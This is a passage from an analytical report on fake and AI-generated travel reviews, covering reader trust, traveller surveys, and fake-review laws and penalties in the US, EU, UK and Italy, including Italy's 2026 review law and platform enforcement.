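A reader who doubts a review may still trust the hotel, since the author may be a guest who used a chatbot to fix her grammar. The Airbnb experiments come closer to measuring trust in a business, because participants rated the host. One participant called using AI a bit lazy and wondered "what else they'll be lazy about". This reaction may not apply to hotel reviews, because a host is responsible for her own profile, while a hotel does not control what its guests write.

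Other research concerns hotels and companies that use AI themselves, and there too it matters whether customers know:

- Hollenbeck, in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, describes research in which disclosing AI use could lower trust in hotels and restaurants, where guests value personal contact.
- Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* reports that replies labelled as AI drew negative reactions even from people who had not written the review. That study was about health care.
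- *Generative AI vs. humans in online hotel review management* used 32,129 hotel reviews and measured how closely managers' unlabelled replies resembled ones that GPT wrote. Under some conditions, closer resemblance went with higher perceived helpfulness.

Booking chatbots are an exception. Texas A&M's *Research finds hotel booking chatbots can 'creep out' customers* (2026) describes a study in which people reacted worst to chatbots that seemed inaccurate, deceptive or intrusive, and clear disclosure improved trust. Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot removes a possible deception, whereas an AI label on a review may suggest one, because readers expect reviews to come from someone who visited.

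Readers who lose trust in a review summary may still book the hotel, so trust and purchase intention need to be measured separately. Jia and colleagues found that people trusted AI summaries less, but this did not significantly reduce their intention to book when the reviews were negative, perhaps because travellers who read about a problem such as bedbugs don't care who summarised the complaint.

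### Have travellers stopped relying on reviews?

Polls suggest that many travellers distrust what they read. In an Icelandair survey of 4,000 people reported by Tourism Update, 78% were concerned about fake or AI-generated reviews, and 57% said such content made it harder to trust what they see online. This is weak evidence because an airline ran the poll, fake and AI-generated reviews were combined in one question, and people can easily say yes when asked whether something concerns them.

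Distrust also predates current worries about AI. An older survey of 23,000 travellers by the travel technology company Travelport found that half were frustrated at not knowing whether reviews were genuine. Yet according to Business Travel Executive, respondents said they "nearly always" used review sites, along with other sources, to find good value. Although this is another company poll, it shows that people can be frustrated with reviews and still use them.

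Attitudes to AI travel tools show the same gap. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) cites a Booking.com survey in which only 6% of respondents fully trusted AI, while 89% wanted to use it to plan future trips. Booking.com sells such tools, so it has an interest in the second figure being high. Still, people often consult sources they don't fully trust, including guidebooks and relatives.

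An undated YouGov survey found that 38% of Americans and 43% of Canadians relied on online reviews for hotels, but a single survey can't show whether that reliance has declined. The German broadcaster DW describes reviews as one of the most important criteria for many people planning holidays, alongside recommendations from friends. Neither source links what people say about trust to what they later booked.

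Changes in behaviour are also easy to misread. People submitted slightly more reviews to Tripadvisor in 2024 than in 2022, but that doesn't measure how many people read them. On Trip.com, users who saw AI summaries opened fewer detailed reviews and bought more, which looks more like convenience than distrust. The Yelp votes suggest that some readers passed over particular reviews, not that they left the site.

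There is reasonable evidence that travellers say they distrust reviews and that they mark down reviews they believe to be AI-written, but no good evidence that they have stopped relying on reviews in general. Researchers could test this with Luca's method, comparing restaurants just above and just below a rounding threshold on Yelp in each year from 2019 to 2026. If readers now give ratings less weight, the extra half star should add less revenue than it used to. Researchers would also have to allow for diners who ask a chatbot where to eat, since the chatbot may use the rating even if the diner never sees it.

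## Laws and platform penalties

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all ban businesses from posting or buying fake reviews. Since April 2026, Italy has also had its own law on reviews of hotels, restaurants and attractions. The bans mainly target businesses and the brokers who supply them with fake reviews. The American, EU and British bans do not apply to a diner who invents a case of food poisoning out of spite, although she breaks Tripadvisor's rules and the restaurant could sue her for defamation. Users acting on their own wrote 39% of the fake reviews that Tripadvisor detected in 2024.

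| | Businesses and brokers | Review sites | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | May not write, sell or buy fake reviews | Not liable for merely hosting them | $51,744 per violation (2024 figure) |
| EU | May not submit or commission false reviews to promote products | Must say whether and how they check reviews | Set by each country; at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border cases |
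| UK | May not submit, commission or supply fake reviews | Must take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them | £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher |
| Italy | May not buy or sell reviews or likes | No duties beyond the EU's | €10 million |

### The American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, issued its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* in August 2024, and it took effect that October. The rule prohibits the sale and purchase of fake reviews, payment for specifically positive or negative ones, and reviews by certain insiders who hide their connection to the business. A review counts as fake if the reviewer does not exist, never used the business or misrepresents the experience. The rule therefore covers a chatbot's account of an invented stay, but not a real guest's notes polished by a chatbot.

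The rule also covers fake signs of popularity on social media, such as follower or view counts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. A resort that buys views for its beach video could be liable even if it never buys or writes a fake review.

The FTC can seek penalties from businesses that knowingly break the rule, as Manatt's *FTC Issues Final Rule Banning Fake Reviews and Testimonials* explains. Because the maximum applies to each violation, it grows with the number of fakes. The restaurant in the earlier example, with annual revenue of 500,000, needed 47 fakes to gain half a star, which might bring in 12,500 to 22,500 a year. If each fake is one violation, the maximum fine is about $2.4 million. Leaving aside exchange rates and other costs, cheating pays on average only if

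extra revenue > chance of a fine × size of the fine

With the American maximum, a less than 1% chance of being fined would make cheating unprofitable. With the British maximum, which is £300,000 for a restaurant this small, the chance would have to be between about 4% and 7.5%. A regulator is unlikely to demand $2.4 million from a small restaurant, so the actual deterrent is weaker and depends heavily on how often the FTC brings cases.

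Tripadvisor's 2024 figures can't show whether the rule reduced fake reviews, because it applied for only the last ten weeks of that year. A better test would compare fake reviews of American and Canadian hotels on the same site, before and after October 2024.

### The EU's ban and its duty to explain

EU law forbids traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews to promote products. It also forbids sites from stating that their reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check. Any trader that gives access to reviews must tell readers whether and how it makes sure those reviews come from real customers. Italy's business ministry, the Ministero delle Imprese e del Made in Italy (2025), sets out these rules in its correspondence with the European Commission about the Italian bill.

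The last duty requires honesty but not verification, so an open platform can meet it by saying clearly that it does not ask for proof of a visit. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must also deal with reports of illegal content, but it has no general duty to monitor what users post.

In December 2014, Italy's competition authority, the Autorità garante della concorrenza e del mercato (AGCM), fined Tripadvisor €500,000 under consumer law for misleading information about the sources of reviews and for inadequate controls on fakes. Tripadvisor challenged the decision in court, so the final sum may differ. Unione Nazionale Consumatori (2025), the consumer association whose complaint started the case, describes the company only as a well-known travel platform.

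In a more recent case, AGCM fined Trustpilot, which hosts reviews of all kinds of business. The decision is in AGCM's *Bollettino n. 12 del 23 marzo 2026* (2026), and *False recensioni addio dal 7 aprile* (Sgarella, 2026) reports that the fine was €4 million. AGCM decided the case before Italy's new review law came into force, so it could already punish a large platform under existing consumer law.

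These fines are evidence of enforcement, but not of a decline in fake reviews. The number of fake reviews Tripadvisor detected doubled between 2022 and 2024, while the EU ban applied, but better detection could explain the whole increase.

### Britain's new powers

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews, hiding negative reviews and presenting inaccurate star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide, without going to court, whether a business has broken the law. According to its *Fake and misleading reviews*, the CMA can also fine a business up to 5% of global turnover for breaking an undertaking (a formal promise to the authority) and up to 1% for withholding information.

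The Act requires more of review sites than the American rule does. According to RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026), a business that confirms that a review is fake must remove it at once, penalise the offender and update star ratings, review counts and AI summaries. Updating the summaries matters for hotels because Tripadvisor updates its own monthly, so praise from a deleted fake could otherwise stay at the top of the page for weeks.

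The CMA spent the first three months helping businesses to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA launches first investigations into fake and misleading reviews* (2026). In March 2026 it opened its first review cases under the Act, against Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat and Pasta Evangelists. It had reached no conclusions when it announced them. None of the five is a hotel or travel site, but two of the cases concern practices familiar from hotels. The CMA is investigating whether Dignity, a funeral company, asked staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers discounts for five-star ones.

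Google's undertakings affect travel more directly because Google Maps hosts hotel reviews. In January 2025 Google promised the CMA that it would improve how it tackles fake reviews and sanction businesses that benefit from them, according to Taylor Wessing's *The CMA steps up its fight against fake reviews* (2026). TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026) notes that these undertakings followed an investigation under the older law, so the new 5% fine may not apply if Google breaks them.

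The CMA has published one measure of its influence. After checking more than 100 review publishers, it sent advisory letters to 54 firms, and 90% of them (about 49) made changes. But the CMA counted changes in firms' behaviour, and a firm can rewrite its review policy without removing any fake reviews. A researcher could test Google's undertakings by comparing suspicious reviews of British and Irish hotels on Google Maps before and after January 2025.

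### How Italy's bill became law

Italy's government approved its bill on fake reviews, *Lotta alle false recensioni*, in January 2025. The original version required reviewers to prove their identity and their visit. It also let owners demand the deletion of "excessive" reviews, without defining the word.

The European Commission asked how knowing a reviewer's personal details would show that she had actually used, for example, a café. It also questioned whether requiring those details was proportionate under data-protection law, and noted that EU rules on unfair commercial practices generally don't allow countries to set stricter ones. Italy first replied that the new requirements applied only to consumers and that platforms did not have to check anything, which left it unclear to whom travellers were supposed to prove their identity.

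After the Commission issued a formal objection, Italy rewrote the text. In its reply of June 2025, the Ministero delle Imprese e del Made in Italy (2025) dropped the identity requirement and replaced regulated codes of conduct with non-binding guidelines. The main change to the demand for identity and proof thus came from Brussels. Parliament then made further changes:

| | Bill, January 2025 | Redraft, June 2025 | Law, March 2026 |
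|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reviewer must prove it | No requirement | No requirement |
| Visit | Reviewer must prove it | Must have taken place | Must have taken place; a receipt creates a presumption |
| Deadline after the visit | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Old reviews | Owner can demand deletion two years after the visit | Owner can report them two years after the visit | Unlawful two years after publication |
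| "Excessive" reviews | Owner can demand deletion | Dropped | Dropped |

A Senate committee added the provision on receipts with strong support from the restaurant federation FIPE, according to Mixer Planet's *Recensioni, approvato un subemendamento*. The Senate held its final vote on 4 March 2026, according to Ascom Bologna's *Scheda tecnica* (2026). The law took effect on 7 April.

### What the Italian law does

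The final text, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 11 marzo 2026, n. 34* (2026), makes a review lawful only if the author personally used the service, posted within 30 days and received no discount or other benefit for the review from the business or its intermediaries. A business can report a review that fails these tests, and the platform handles it under the Digital Services Act. Removal is not automatic, and the law sets no fine for the traveller.

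These tests exclude some useful reviews. The same-sex couple whom a restaurant turned away apparently cannot lawfully review it, because they never used its services. AGCM's draft guidelines of June 2026, *Schema di linee guida volte a orientare le imprese*, leave room for reviews by people who never completed a purchase, but only in sectors outside this law.

Some fake reviews pass the same tests. A hotel manager's brother who stayed at the hotel can lawfully post a five-star review within 30 days if he received nothing in return, even if he hides the relationship. Someone who invents a visit can also invent a recent date to meet the deadline. An honest guest who waits six weeks misses it, although Booking.com accepts reviews for 90 days and Tripadvisor for a year. Receipts are also weak evidence against boosting, because a café owner can print one for a sale that never happened.

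The ban on buying and selling reviews, likes and other interactions is more promising. It applies even if no one later publishes them. AGCM can investigate offenders and fine them up to €10 million under Italy's Consumer Code. It would not need to prove impersonation, the offence in the PromoSalento case, so a broker could no longer escape punishment by dividing the work among many writers.

Businesses may find the law's two-year limit its most useful part. The limit applies to both good and bad reviews, but the business decides which ones to report. If a hotel with 100 reviews averaging 3.9 stars has ten old one-star reviews removed, its simple average rises to just over 4.2. The gain would be smaller on a site that gives old reviews less weight. Because the law exempts reviews published before it took effect, no review can reach the limit until April 2028.

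### Privacy, free speech and missing praise

Unione Nazionale Consumatori objected to the original bill in March 2025. It argued that proof of identity could expose people's spending, tastes and way of life, and that readers choosing a hotel care whether the reviewer stayed there, not about the reviewer's name. It also said that requiring reviews to be detailed and not excessive violated free speech. Parliament's final text contains neither requirement, so these objections mostly no longer apply.

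The association expected obstacles to discourage honest reviews from satisfied guests more than from angry ones, who are more determined to be heard. For example, a hotel that would normally receive 80 five-star and 20 one-star reviews would average 4.2. If the rules deterred a hypothetical 20% of the happy guests and 5% of the angry ones, the average would fall to 4.08 with no change in the hotel. The longer deadline should reduce this effect, and travellers who have never heard of the law will presumably write as before.

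AGCM's guidelines could matter more than the law's wording. The consumer group Assoutenti said the law needed them to become fully operational, according to CE Report's *Italy tightens controls on hotel, restaurant reviews* (2026). AGCM adopted them on 13 October 2026, according to Bernardini's *Recensioni online sotto controllo* (2026). Help Consumatori's *Recensioni online, l'Antitrust pubblica le linee guida per contrastare quelle false* reports that they suggest businesses ask for a receipt, card statement or booking number, email a confirmation link, or use software to look for bursts of reviews from one IP address.

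The June draft also said that the reviewer has the initial burden of proving that a disputed review is authentic. If platforms follow that approach, a guest who paid cash and threw away the receipt could have an honest review removed when the hotel objects. The draft advised against automatically deleting reviews that software flags as suspicious and recommended a quick further check, which would protect some honest guests.

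The rules on incentivised reviews remain unclear. Under the law, a review is not lawful if it results from a discount or benefit, but the draft guidelines called for businesses to label incentivised reviews, which implied that some were acceptable. Assoutenti was still complaining about this ambiguity in October, according to Help Consumatori's *Recensioni online, Assoutenti*. The ambiguity could affect Expedia Group, which may reward travellers for reviews regardless of what they write.

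AGCM must monitor the law's effects and report to parliament every year, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reports that the authority will revise the guidelines within a year. No report can cover a full year of the law before April 2027. A count of removed reviews would not be enough to judge the law, because removals could rise through better enforcement against fakes or through more successful complaints by hotels about honest critics. Researchers could compare Italian hotels with Spanish and Greek ones, as Gu and Spann did for the ChatGPT ban, and look separately at the number of reviews, their ratings and the gap between open and booking-verified sites.

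### Penalties that platforms impose

Tripadvisor can act without a court or regulator. It lowers an offender's ranking for a year and puts a red badge on the listings of repeat offenders. If each place gained in the ranking adds about 10% to a hotel's clicks, as Ghose and colleagues found, a hotel that drops from first to tenth loses 58% of its clicks. In 2024, Tripadvisor also warned around 9,000 businesses over incentives. A warning is a milder penalty, but it may be enough to stop a manager who did not know that rewarding staff for reviews that praise them by name broke the rules.

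Travellers see few of Tripadvisor's penalties. In 2022 the company penalised about 100 businesses for every red warning badge it issued, and a guest who sees a hotel ranked tenth can't tell that it was demoted for cheating. Tripadvisor has some reason to issue badges sparingly, because a rival can post obviously fake five-star reviews to get an innocent hotel punished. But a private penalty doesn't warn guests who find the hotel through a search engine and look only at its score.

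The best evidence that such penalties work comes from Yelp, where Watson and colleagues found that inflated ratings fell back to the baseline after public alerts appeared. Part of the fall may have come from warned customers rating more harshly. Tripadvisor could test its own penalties more cleanly by randomly choosing which first-time offenders receive a badge, then comparing how many in each group cheat again.

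In October 2023, Amazon, Booking.com, Expedia Group, Glassdoor, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot announced the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, to agree on standards and definitions and to share information about how fake-review sellers operate. This could help platforms act against brokers who lose their accounts on one site and move to another. Shared definitions would also make the platforms' figures easier to compare, though Expedia Group and Tripadvisor still use different definitions. Membership does not guarantee good conduct, as AGCM's fine on Trustpilot shows.

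The EU also has a voluntary code on reviews, which large platforms and tourism businesses helped write, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Recensioni trasparenti e veritiere, si muove anche l'Ue*. Signatories that ignore it may face penalties, including damage to their reputation. Neither the coalition's announcement nor the code is evidence that fake reviews have declined. The coalition could show how useful it is by publishing how many fraudulent accounts its members caught using information from other members.

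### Must a traveller label AI text?

In the EU, a guest who uses a chatbot to write a review of her stay almost certainly does not have to disclose it. The AI Act requires professional users to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guest is using the chatbot for a personal, non-professional purpose, which the Act excludes from the duties of users. The Act also requires companies that provide text generators to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in their output, but the mark may disappear when the guest edits the text or pastes it into a review form.

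The FTC's rule and the British ban apply only to reviews that mislead people, and neither requires an AI label on a truthful review. Yelp and Tripadvisor go further than these laws by banning AI-written reviews as company policy.

China is an exception. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require users who publish AI-generated content, including text, to declare it with the platform's labelling tool. As worded, the measures cover a traveller who posts a chatbot-written review of a Shanghai hotel.

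When reviews carry no labels, the CMA advises British readers to be wary of any that seem too slick and to trust their instincts. This advice is doubtful because people in Meng and colleagues' experiment did hardly better than guessing. A compulsory label might not help much either. Sellers of fakes could leave it off, and honest guests who used it would probably lose readers' trust, as Knight and colleagues' experiments suggest.
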